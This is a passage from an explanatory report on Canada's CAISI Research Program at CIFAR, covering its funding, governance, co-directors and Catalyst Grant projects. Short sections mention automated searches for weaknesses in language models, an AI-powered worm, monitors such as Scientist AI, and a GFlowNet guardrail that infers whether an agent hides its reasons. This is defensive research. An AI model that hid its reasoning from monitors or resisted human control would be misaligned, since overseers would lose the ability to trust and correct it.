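# The CAISI Research Program at CIFAR and its co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis

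## How the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research through CIFAR

The CAISI Research Program at CIFAR pays academics to study the risks of artificial intelligence and ways of reducing them. The Canadian government funds the program through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which opened in November 2024. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto charity that funds research and runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a federal effort to build up AI research and talent in Canada. The program's co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal.

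An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies what can go wrong with them. Several governments founded one after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) houses the Canadian institute. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists the dangers that worried governments at the summit, including disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons.

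Canada pledged money for AI safety in April 2024. At a second summit in Seoul the next month, governments announced a network to link their safety institutes. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says Canada was a founding member of the network, although the institute had not yet opened. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it in Montréal on 12 November 2024, shortly before the network first met in San Francisco.

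The initials cause some confusion because the United States has a separate CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ISED lists the American office as one of Canada's nine counterparts in the network, and the OECD's policy database distinguishes the Canadian one by listing it as *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026).

The Canadian institute does research and gives guidance, but it isn't a regulator. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), its job is to assess risks, test systems and develop advice on handling what it finds. The release doesn't give it the power to keep a model off the market.

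### Where the C$50 million goes

The 2024 federal budget gave the institute C$50 million over five years, about 2 percent of the C$2.4 billion it put into AI. CIFAR runs C$27 million of the institute's funding, or 54 percent. The other C$23 million has to cover the institute's office inside ISED and the government's own research projects, but the launch release does not give the split.

CIFAR receives its share under a contribution agreement, a federal contract that pays a recipient for a stated purpose over a fixed period. In the public register of grants and contributions, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dates this one from 8 November 2024, four days before the launch, to 31 March 2029. Spread evenly, that comes to a little over C$6 million a year. ISED also lists the results that it expects:

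- new or better scientific knowledge, skills and infrastructure
- collaboration among universities, government, companies and research institutions
- "AI Safety knowledge resources" for Canadian policy makers
- training and retention of highly qualified people
- a contribution from Canadian research to knowledge transfer

These targets are loose. The register entry gives no number of projects, papers or trainees, and no measure of whether any AI system became safer. CIFAR could probably meet most of the targets by paying competent researchers to work together in Canada and publish what they find. The target about policy makers is more demanding because it implies findings that officials can use.

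### Academic projects and government projects

The institute's research has two streams, which differ mainly in who chooses the questions. Academics propose and lead the projects funded through CIFAR. In the other stream, the government decides what it needs to know and has the work done through the National Research Council, the federal government's own research organisation.

The government-directed projects tend to address government concerns. Brooks (2024) gave cybersecurity and national security as examples in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, an article for CIFAR written when the institute opened. According to ISED's briefing note, 13 projects had begun, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The note is dated September 2025 but mentions events from that November,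 so the count is probably from late 2025 or later.

The government side also handles work with other countries' institutes. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests, led by Singapore and the UK, of how models behave in different languages. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), and the network published a research agenda on it in July 2025. The institute has also signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, to collaborate on safety research and testing.

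The institute also advises other testers. Its blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026, covers practices for reporting evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. These practices are meant to help readers understand the results and judge how far to trust them. A model's score can change a good deal with the wording of the prompts and the tools the tester allows, so an official may learn very little from the score alone.

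The academic stream covers a wider range of topics. Brooks named the detection of AI-generated disinformation, the safe use of AI in health care and other high-risk settings, and privacy as areas where Canadian researchers had already begun work. Because academics choose what to study, the government can't simply order an answer. If a minister wants to know whether a detector catches a new kind of deepfake, the National Research Council can take that on as a project, while CIFAR can only put the topic in a call for proposals and hope that somebody good applies. But academics can also find problems that nobody in the department had thought to ask about.

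### From the department to a grant

A dollar on its way to a university laboratory passes through these steps:

1. ISED signs the contribution agreement with CIFAR. This fixes the total, the purpose, the end date and the expected results.
2. CIFAR sets up and manages the program. It names the co-directors and recruits a Research Council to guide the work.
3. The Research Council, under the two co-directors, advises CIFAR on how to deliver the program.
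4. CIFAR issues a call for proposals, and researchers answer with projects of their own design.
5. CIFAR announces the awards and funds the teams.

CIFAR named Papernot and Régis co-directors in December 2024 and named the rest of the council on 3 February 2025. It announced the program's first grants that June, about seven months after the agreement began. These were ten Catalyst Grants, which are short awards for new lines of research.

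In its recruitment notice of late 2024, CIFAR described a council whose members meet monthly over Zoom and receive a small annual honorarium. CIFAR reserved three places for members at large, open to anyone active in the Canadian AI ecosystem, from any discipline or sector, with expertise in AI safety. Applicants had to send a CV and a statement of up to 250 words.

*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) listed the council's eleven members and their posts. Eight, including both co-directors, held positions at Canada's national AI institutes: three at Mila in Montréal, three at the Vector Institute in Toronto and two at Amii in Edmonton. The other three were Mathias Lécuyer, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, Joel Martin of the National Research Council and Elissa Strome of CIFAR. Most members worked in computing or managed AI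 institutes, while Régis worked in law and Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta worked in philosophy and media studies.

CIFAR's recruitment notice gives the council the task of "providing advice and guidance", and Brooks also describes it as advising CIFAR. Neither text names the person or committee that gives an award final approval, so it is not entirely clear how much power the council has. Because CIFAR holds the contract, it has to answer to ISED for the spending whatever the council recommends.

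The small size of Canada's AI safety field also makes conflicts of interest likely. Its researchers are concentrated at the same three institutes that supply most of the council, so council members will often know the applicants, and some will work at the same institute. This is common in specialised science funding, and the usual remedy is a rule that members leave the room when a colleague's proposal is discussed. Neither the recruitment notice nor the membership announcement mentions such a rule.

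### What "independent" means when a department pays

People sometimes describe research of this kind as independent. That is fair if the word refers to the choice of scientific question. Academics write the proposals, a charity runs the competition, and ISED has no seat on the Research Council. (Martin is a federal official, but from the agency that runs the government-directed projects.)

It is less fair if it means freedom from the government's interests. ISED wrote the purpose of the money into the agreement and decides whether the funding continues after March 2029. The department also funds CIFAR's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which pays for the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, long-term research appointments held by five of the eleven council members. If those five criticised the government's approach to AI, they would be criticising a major source of their own research money. None of this shows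 that ISED has pressured anyone. The most important term would be whether the department can review results before researchers publish them, but the register entry is only a summary and doesn't cover this.

Government influence over the agenda is easier to see. For 2025–26, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) gave the institute three priorities: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how those systems work and interact with the real world, and developing techniques to make them safer. These are broad enough to fit nearly any serious proposal. The institute also takes advice on research priorities from a federal panel that began work in February 2025. ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* introduces the panel and its chair, Yoshua Bengio.

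Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded Mila, leads the international scientific report on AI safety, which CIFAR used as its first guide to the program's priority areas. He does not sit on the Research Council, but through the report his view of which risks matter could influence the program before the council had met.

### Who runs the federal office

Strome's title is often misstated. CIFAR's announcements of November 2024 and February 2025 list her as executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR. Her position is with the charity, and her seat on the Research Council comes with it.

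Some secondary sites say that Strome runs the federal institute instead. In September 2025, Werner (2024) added an update to *Canada Launches National AI Safety Institute to Address Risks and Build Trust* stating that the government had appointed Strome, "formerly of CIFAR", as the institute's first executive director in February 2025. CIFAR still listed her in her old post on 3 February 2025, though she could have moved later that month. But neither ISED's briefing note nor the institute's website mentions the appointment, and the most likely explanation is that somebody confused two organisations with overlapping names.

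It is harder to establish who heads the office. The institute's website gives a shared email address but no director's name, which is odd for a body that exists partly to build public trust in AI. Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister in the industry department, has answered questions in Parliament that touched on the institute, but the transcript on openparliament.ca identifies Schaan only by that rank.

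### New money in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy called AI for All, which promises the institute another C$50 million. He described the expansion as a way to conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also allocates the new money to tracking emerging risks and advancing technical research.

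That wording allows more grants through CIFAR, but the strategy assigns CIFAR no share of the C$50 million. It does support a larger AI Chairs program at CIFAR, which is to grow from 130 researchers to nearly 200. McLauchlan (2026) also reported the Chairs and the institute's C$50 million as separate commitments in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. Some of the new Chairs may well work on safety, but a Chair supports a researcher's career and does not add to the CAISI Research Program's grant budget.

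The original C$27 million is still the only federal money publicly earmarked for the program. If all of the new C$50 million stays within government, CIFAR's share of the institute's funding will fall from 54 percent to 27 percent, even though its C$27 million will not have been cut. The institute would then mainly evaluate models, with academic grants as a secondary role.

Three months later, in September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a larger sum in joint funding for LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. Yoon (2026), in *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*, put Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at 100 million euros. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, called Canada's role "very leading", according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. LawZero (2026) described the combined commitment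 as "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be lower.

Canada's pledge to LawZero is more than five times what CIFAR has for the whole program, and three times the institute's original budget, but it serves a different purpose. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system that would monitor other AI systems and set limits on those that act on their own. The money will pay for research staff, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). A grant program of C$6 million a year could not pay for computing at that scale.

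The government has in effect put a large sum behind a single technical idea, LawZero's Scientist AI, and much smaller sums behind a range of projects through CIFAR. Scientist AI could matter far more than anything the program funds if it works, but the smaller projects have the advantage of not all depending on the same assumption. The question about independence is also more acute for LawZero, which chose non-profit status partly to insulate itself from government pressure and now has two governments among its major funders.

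## Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis: their research and their priorities for the program

CIFAR appointed Papernot and Régis as co-directors on 12 December 2024, a month after CAISI opened. Papernot studies how AI systems fail under attack and how they leak private data, and Régis studies the laws and institutions that govern the use of AI. Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, listed their duties as chairing the Research Council and giving the program scientific leadership. Brooks also wrote that the council would "set priorities and make funding decisions", a stronger role than the advisory one described in CIFAR's other notices.

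Papernot trained as an engineer in Lyon and earned a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University. He is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a faculty member at the Vector Institute, and he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2019. CIFAR credits him and his collaborators with the first practical "black-box" attacks on deep neural networks, which fool a model without access to its internal workings (*Nicolas Papernot*). His group also works on machine unlearning, which means removing someone's data from a model already trained on it.

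Régis has a doctorate in law from the University of Toronto and a certificate in clinical ethics from Geneva. She is a full professor at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila. She has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in AI and human rights since 2023. Since January 2024, she has directed social innovation and international policy at IVADO, an AI research consortium based at her university. In the interview *Inspiring women in AI*, she traced her interest in the field to the 2018 Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles that experts and members of the public wrote together.

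Both seem to have still been co-directors in 2026. IVADO's page *Catherine Régis* lists her as co-director and cites a newspaper article of 21 March 2026. CIFAR's profiles of Régis and Papernot give them the same title and, though undated, carry a 2026 copyright notice. An IVADO press release from October 2026 omits the role from her titles, but press releases often shorten such lists.

### PATE: learning from private data by a noisy vote

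A model trained on medical records can memorise some of them, and an attacker can sometimes recover them by querying the model or inspecting its parameters. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, proposed a defence that Papernot worked on at Google as a doctoral student. They called it Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. It takes five steps:

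1. Split the private data into separate slices, with each record in only one slice.
2. Train a "teacher" model on each slice.
3. Show every teacher the same public, unlabelled example and count the votes for each possible label.
4. Add random noise to each count, and release only the label with the highest noisy total.
5. Train a "student" model on public examples labelled this way, and publish only the student.

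Suppose that, of 250 teachers shown a handwritten digit, 200 vote for 7, 30 vote for 1, and the other 20 split about evenly among the remaining digits. The experiments added noise to each total, raising or lowering it by an average of 20 votes. If the noise takes 14 votes from 7 and gives 22 to 1, the totals become 186 and 52, and the student still learns that the digit is a 7. With a lead this large, the noise would change the answer less than once in 500 tries.

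If one person withdraws their record, only the teacher that trained on it can change its vote. The count might go from 200–30 to 199–31, which makes almost no difference.

The noise matters more when the vote is close. If the vote is 110 to 105 and one teacher switches sides, the lead falls from five to three, and an attacker who could see the exact counts would notice. The noise makes the runner-up win about 44 percent of the time before the switch and 46 percent after it, so an attacker who sees only the winning label learns very little about whether that person's record was in the data.

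Differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of this kind of protection, makes the idea exact. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 2.04, one record can make an outcome at most about 7.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Each vote weakens the privacy guarantee slightly, so the student gets a limited number of labels. After that, the public can query the student as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee further.

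Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Labels from teachers | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

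The MNIST result was impressive because privacy reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the best earlier method had reached 97 percent with a much weaker privacy guarantee, an ε of 8. On SVHN, the student needed 1,000 labels to do well, which raised ε to 8.19. At that level, one training example can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,600. This is a weak formal guarantee, but ε is a worst-case bound and the real leakage may be far smaller.

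PATE works with any kind of teacher model, as *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), the follow-up paper, also emphasises. In principle, hospitals could each train a teacher on their own records without pooling the data. But the method needs many teachers, each with enough data to be accurate, and similar public data for the student. Papernot and colleagues expected tasks with more possible labels to need more teachers. PATE is therefore not well suited to a chatbot, which picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

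### Model collapse and the value of real data

Papernot also co-authored the best-known work on model collapse, which can happen when AI models learn from the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov led the research. The team posted a first paper, *The Curse of Recursion*, in 2023, and *Nature* published a later one in 2024. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that over repeated rounds of such training, rare cases disappear and the models drift towards a poor approximation of the original data.

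Rare cases can disappear because each model learns from a finite sample. If a word occurs once in a million-word text, a model that learns the word frequencies perfectly and writes a million words of its own has a 37 percent chance of never using that word. If it doesn't use the word, a new model trained only on its output has no way to learn it. A word that occurs five times has less than a 1 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, though its count can drift down in later rounds.

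*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) mathematically analyzes simple cases like this one and shows that forgetting can be slow, since the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

Later work found that model collapse depends largely on whether developers keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that successive models tended towards collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the real data, but avoided it when the synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data. The result held across a range of model sizes and designs, including models that generate images and molecular structures.

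Theoretical results are similar. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites numerous studies finding that error stays within a limit when synthetic data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews theoretical results, one of which requires more than a negligible share of real data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics have also argued that the severe forms of collapse rest on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

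So the finding is better read as a warning against discarding human data than as a prediction that AI will degrade. A company with a good archive of human writing can protect its models fairly easily. New data from the web is harder to handle because it mixes human and machine text. Even with a limit on its overall error, a model could also get worse on rare cases, such as a rare disease or a minority language.

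### Papernot's case for outside testing

In June 2026, Papernot's lab showed that an AI-powered computer worm is feasible and announced the finding to give defenders a head start. That September, he called for independent testing of powerful AI models in an interview with Adina Bresge (Pinto, 2026).

Papernot argues that many systems are safe today only because attacking them isn't worth the effort, and that AI greatly reduces that effort. As part of the response, he recommends ordinary security work, such as stronger authentication and better protection of critical systems, which he thinks is easier than relying on a very sophisticated AI defence.

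The other part is transparency. If only the company that built a model can examine it, everyone else has to take the company's word that it is safe. Cryptography could in principle let a company prove facts about its system without revealing trade secrets, but Papernot says it still takes too much computation to use at scale. Until that changes, he wants independent evaluations, clearer testing methods and more openness about how companies build and deploy models.

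He thinks universities could serve as a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public. Universities already work under strict ethical and security rules and expect to publish what they find. Their researchers could test powerful models in contained environments, try to break the safeguards and report the results. Companies would gain credibility that they can't easily earn alone, and governments could rely on the findings without seeming to interfere.

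A university can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees to share it, and the Canadian institute can't force the company to. Testing also takes computing power, and in February 2025 Papernot said that Ottawa's C$2 billion commitment to computing was "really just keeping us afloat". Universities also aren't wholly independent of the companies, since many AI researchers take industry money. Papernot held a Google fellowship as a doctoral student. A testing scheme would need rules about funding and who decides what gets published.

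### Régis on rights, health care and remedies

Régis told Brooks that anticipating risks and finding ways to minimise them comes naturally to a legal scholar. She works with other disciplines to identify the human rights that an AI system might infringe, and she wants monitoring and remedies from the system's development through its use. Remedies are needed because prevention sometimes fails. If a hospital's AI tool wrongly moves some patients down a waiting list, somebody has to notice, the patients need somewhere to complain, and someone needs the authority to fix the tool.

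Health care is her main field of application. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, reviewed the literature on AI in medicine and sorted its problems into six groups:

- privacy
- individual autonomy
- bias
- responsibility and liability
- evaluation and oversight
- work, professions and the job market

Their main argument is that health professionals need to distinguish law from ethics. Law is a binding minimum, enforced through courts and penalties. It defines what a doctor can do, while ethics is voluntary and concerns what they should do. A hospital could comply with the law and still treat its patients badly, or follow an ethics charter that gives an injured patient nothing to enforce.

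Deep learning is hard to reconcile with many privacy laws, which require an organisation to state in advance why it is collecting data and to process no more than it needs. Developers often want large amounts of data before they know which parts will be useful. Removing identifying details only partly helps, because an algorithm that links datasets can sometimes re-identify people, and heavier anonymisation makes the data less useful. Corfmat and colleagues, who include a human rights scholar, conclude that legislators will probably have to revisit or relax some of these principles if they want AI to spread widely in medicine.

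They propose three priorities: training health professionals, supporting them while they use AI, and building legal and ethical thinking into the tools. The priorities are sensible but general. The paper is a review and tests none of them in a hospital.

Régis's work on elections is more specific. In *AI in the Ballot Box*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues (2025) recommended that governments update electoral rules, for example by prohibiting misleading AI-generated content, and that political parties adopt a code of conduct for their own use of AI. They also recommended that electoral authorities set up independent teams to prevent and respond to disruption, and that governments jointly create "International AI Electoral Trustkeepers", with protocols for dealing with interference from abroad.

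The fourth idea reflects Régis's interest in global governance. She has argued that countries need to coordinate to agree on red lines, protect human rights, limit market concentration and narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. But coordination is slowest where it is most needed, because a government that benefits from election interference has little reason to help stop it. The party code is similarly weak because, in the terms of her health-care paper, it belongs to ethics, and a party that breaks it may face only embarrassment.

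By October 2026 Régis was putting more weight on enforcement. IVADO had commissioned a report from the Eon Institute on sexual deepfakes and other intimate images that people in Canada and Mexico make or share with AI without the subject's consent. In an accompanying statement, published in IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l'IA* (2026), she said that states, and particularly middle powers such as Canada and Mexico, should act together when uses of AI damage people's dignity, rights and safety. She called for clear rules and for institutions capable of applying them. The report, which she did not write, helps explain her call for capable institutions. Mexico already has a law against such images, but only 0.5 percent of complaints there reach the courts.

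Régis doesn't think that experts should settle these questions alone. She helped organise a mock trial of AI for November 2026, with the audience as jury. She told Augereau (2026), in *Colloque en lumière : « Juger l’IA »*, that AI is a technology that human choices shape, not a miracle or an inevitable threat.

### What the co-directors wanted to fund first

The co-directors set out their priorities in early 2025, as the program opened its first call for proposals. Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, listed three early topics: identifying AI-generated content, training language models on machine-made data, and protecting privacy in fields such as health care. The last two are close to Papernot's research, and Régis specializes in health care. Papernot said the program would try to answer some of the questions in Bengio's International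 AI Safety Report.

They gave more detail in a CIFAR webinar that February. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the program would initially focus on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and discrimination, and not on the possibility that AI far more intelligent than humans could threaten humanity's survival.

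The program would not fund research on AI's environmental effects, such as its energy use, because the co-directors had limited resources and wanted to keep them on safety. This is defensible for a budget of C$27 million, since studying energy use requires different expertise and other funders can support that work. But it leaves out a harm that some people count as part of AI safety in the broad sense.

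They also presented safety as a condition of adoption. Papernot called it "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI", and Régis said people won't adopt AI if they don't think it is safe. It is doubtful that adoption works this way in practice. Two months earlier, Papernot had told Brooks that organisations were quickly adopting AI in real-world settings, and they were not waiting for the safety research. Régis made a stronger point when she said that unanticipated safety problems could set adoption back later. Linking safety to adoption also suited a government that wanted more AI in the economy, and it gave ministers who cared mainly about growth a reason to pay for safety research.

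### Whether the most serious risks should come first

Before the webinar, Matthew da Mota and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, had questioned whether the institute would prioritise the most significant risks of next-generation systems. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (2024), published in Tech Policy Press on the day CIFAR announced the co-directors, they wanted the institute to focus mainly on global catastrophes, such as the misuse of advanced AI or a loss of human control over it.

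One of their reasons was that countries can only deal with these risks together. Another was that Canada could earn a central place in international discussions by working on the hardest safety problems, even though it probably won't produce the next OpenAI, since advanced AI systems may cost tens of billions of dollars to develop.

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs were writing about the whole institute, and they described CIFAR's stream as covering both "immediate and long-term frontier AI risks". The co-directors had likewise told Brooks that AI raises challenges "at different time horizons". So the program could fund work on catastrophic risks, and the dispute is about what scarce money should fund first.

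In Lowey's account, the co-directors gave reasons for starting where they did, but not a full argument for leaving existential risk until later. Bengio's report had laid out the evidence on current and emerging harms, policy makers needed research they could use, and Canadians had to be able to trust AI systems. Papernot added that even developers understand little about how general-purpose models operate. His point is a partial answer to the critics, because better ways to test and monitor a model could help with both a biased hiring tool and a system that resists human control.

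But the overlap is only partial. A good deepfake detector doesn't help keep an advanced AI system under control, and research on control may take years to produce results, which is a reason to start early. "Initially" also sets no date for moving on. The critics were right to worry that a small program could spend most of its time on the harms that are easiest to demonstrate.

They also asked for research on governance, including who should decide when a company may build a system with dangerous capabilities. The choice of a legal scholar as co-director partly met that request. The program moved closer to their position on catastrophic risk in 2025 by joining the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In 2026, Papernot warned about AI-driven cyberattacks, an example of the misuse of advanced AI, which da Mota and Cass-Beggs had named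 as one of two dangers.

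## Catalyst Grants: short awards for new research

A Catalyst Grant pays a small academic team to try a new idea in AI safety for a year or two. CIFAR has run two competitions. Computer scientists led most of the projects in the first, while the second required project leaders from the social sciences and humanities.

| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2025 | October 2025 |
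| Maximum award | C$100,000 | C$140,000 |
| Length | One year | Up to two years |
| Projects expected | Up to six | Up to six |
| Projects funded | Ten, in June 2025 | Eight, in March 2026 |

Hemmadi reported the terms of the first call, and *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) listed the winners. Each project received the full C$100,000 and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. An even split would give two researchers C$50,000 each and leave nothing for equipment, so teams that hired two probably also needed other funding.

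All ten of the earlier projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, but only two of the eight later projects did.

### How CIFAR chooses projects

The second call for proposals, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, required each proposal to have one or two principal investigators, each with a faculty affiliation at a Canadian university. Applicants had six weeks to submit a budget and a project description of up to seven pages.

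The award covers salaries, students, equipment, travel and the work of turning findings into policy or tools. Computing is limited to 20 percent of a project's costs, or C$28,000 of the largest award. That is enough for experiments on existing models but far too little to train a leading one.

The Research Council and outside experts score each proposal on five criteria:

- potential societal impact (35 percent)
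- originality and significance (25 percent)
- the applicants' research excellence (15 percent)
- feasibility (15 percent)
- the mix of disciplines on the team (10 percent)

Under these weights, a little-known professor can beat a famous one by having a more striking idea. But the heaviest criterion is also the hardest to judge in advance, and it gives applicants a reason to promise a lot. This call also has no rule on conflicts of interest, though the outside experts provide some protection against them.

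Winners report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing. They also present their findings to the council and at the program's annual meeting. The call doesn't require them to publish anything, so the public might never learn what they found.

### The first ten projects

Brooks sorted the first cohort into misinformation, trustworthy language models and safety in real-world use. Three of the projects, on foreign influence campaigns, hidden explanations and chemistry laboratories, get a fuller account below. The other seven were:

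- **Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung:** defending knowledge graphs, the networks of linked facts behind many search tools, against false entries.
- **Mijung Park:** stopping diffusion models, which include many image generators, from producing explicit content or reproducing private training data.
- **Gillian Hadfield:** using debate to improve how AI agents reason about social norms.
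- **Gauthier Gidel:** automating the search for weaknesses in language models.
- **Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel:** testing models that handle several kinds of data, for use in robotics, coding and autonomous driving.
- **Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo:** helping software engineers understand and control AI coding tools.
- **Sheila McIlraith:** turning an organisation's written rules into limits on AI agents.

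At least one paper, *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (November 2026), credits a Catalyst Grant by name. Its subject and Toronto funders suggest that it came from McIlraith's project. The acknowledgements also list a federal research council, Canada's signals intelligence agency and the AI Chairs program, so the Catalyst Grant paid for only part of the work.

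### CIPHER: finding foreign influence campaigns

Matthew Taylor, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Brian McQuinn, who studies conflict at the University of Regina, lead CIPHER. Their tool helps civil society groups spot foreign influence campaigns. These groups had asked for such a tool but lacked the expertise to build it, according to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain*. The grant's main aim was to build and rigorously evaluate a proof of concept for detecting Russian operations in text and images.

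The CIPHER project predates the grant. The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe* says the project began three years earlier under CIFAR's AI safety program, but that program dates only from late 2024. Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026) instead traces CIPHER to an earlier report by McQuinn and his colleagues, which found pro-Kremlin accounts targeting both far-right and far-left groups in Canada.

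Kolga, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and National Unity Under Threat*, describe how the tool works:

1. CIPHER collects public material from social media, news sites, blogs and forums.
2. It extracts features such as wording, timing, connections and audience engagement.
3. It groups the material into narratives and looks for unusual or coordinated amplification.
4. Models built with experts add assumptions about who runs such campaigns and how.
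5. Human analysts check the sources, the strength of the evidence and other possible explanations.

The last step matters because campaigns make up a small share of what people post. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts belong to a campaign, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 campaign posts and 495 innocent ones, so about 85 percent of its alarms would be false. CIPHER's real error rates could be much better or worse, and Kolga and colleagues don't give them in their methodology section.

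The best evidence for CIPHER so far is an account from one user, Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch. He told The Kyiv Independent that the tool cut an analysis from half a day or more to a few hours and was "scarily accurate". But Kolga is also one of the experts who inform the algorithm and review its output, so his opinion can't replace an independent test.

In October 2025, four months after the award, McQuinn, Taylor and Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland founded a company, Cipher AI, to develop CIPHER commercially. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) described the system as still under development in January 2026. In February, it could analyse only Russian campaigns.

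The company's first report as a commercial operation, which McQuinn and Kolga wrote with two others, covers foreign interference in the debate over Alberta's independence. It says foreigners are exploiting the separatist movement but did not create it. Over four months, the Canadian section of the pro-Russian Pravda network ran 67 articles about Alberta or Canada as a "51st state", compared with 14 mentions of Ontario. The count is useful evidence of Russian interest, but a keyword search could produce it.

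The Alberta debate also shows how hard it is to label a claim as false. In February, McQuinn cited a Russian outlet's report, flagged by CIPHER, that Alberta was moving towards independence. The Canadian Press called the report factually incorrect because no formal process was under way. By May, Kolga and colleagues were predicting that false narratives would appear during a referendum campaign that summer and autumn. The Russian report may still have been misleading in February, but a true/false label would have become outdated.

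Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist at McMaster University, worries about giving one technology the authority to judge what is true. In BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*, van der Linden says people set an algorithm's parameters, and a company seeking profit or influenced by government may not set them in the public interest. Van der Linden's own lab is building a rival detector, but the concern is reasonable. Cipher AI hopes to sell to federal departments, and human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers also helped shape the model.

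### Yoshua Bengio: inferring hidden explanations

A language model can give a convincing reason for its answer even when that reason has little to do with how it reached the answer. Bengio's project trains AI to explain what humans say, looks for the hidden reasons behind an AI's output, and checks how accurate the explanations are. According to Brooks, the ultimate aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

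The method uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. *Flow of Spans* (2026) explains that these learn to produce objects with a probability proportional to a score, or "reward". For an explanation, a natural score is how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how likely it would make the statement. Suppose a review says that a laptop's battery lasts two days:

| Explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Chance it produces the review | Score | Share of total |
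|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The battery is good | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 70% |
| The reviewer was paid | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 25% |
| The reviewer was mistaken | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5% |

A system that looks only for the highest score would always answer that the battery is good. A GFlowNet would give the paid-reviewer explanation a quarter of the time. This is valuable in a safety monitor because a 25 percent chance that an agent is hiding something is a good reason to stop it and check.

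Real statements have far too many possible explanations to list, so the network builds them piece by piece. Each unfinished explanation has a flow, F, equal to the total score of all the ways to finish it. "The reviewer was" has a flow of 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The total is 0.20, so the network should begin this way 30 percent of the time and then continue with "paid" five times out of six, which gives the right 25 percent overall. For text, the rule that training tries to satisfy is

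F(shorter text) × probability of continuing to the longer text = F(longer text)

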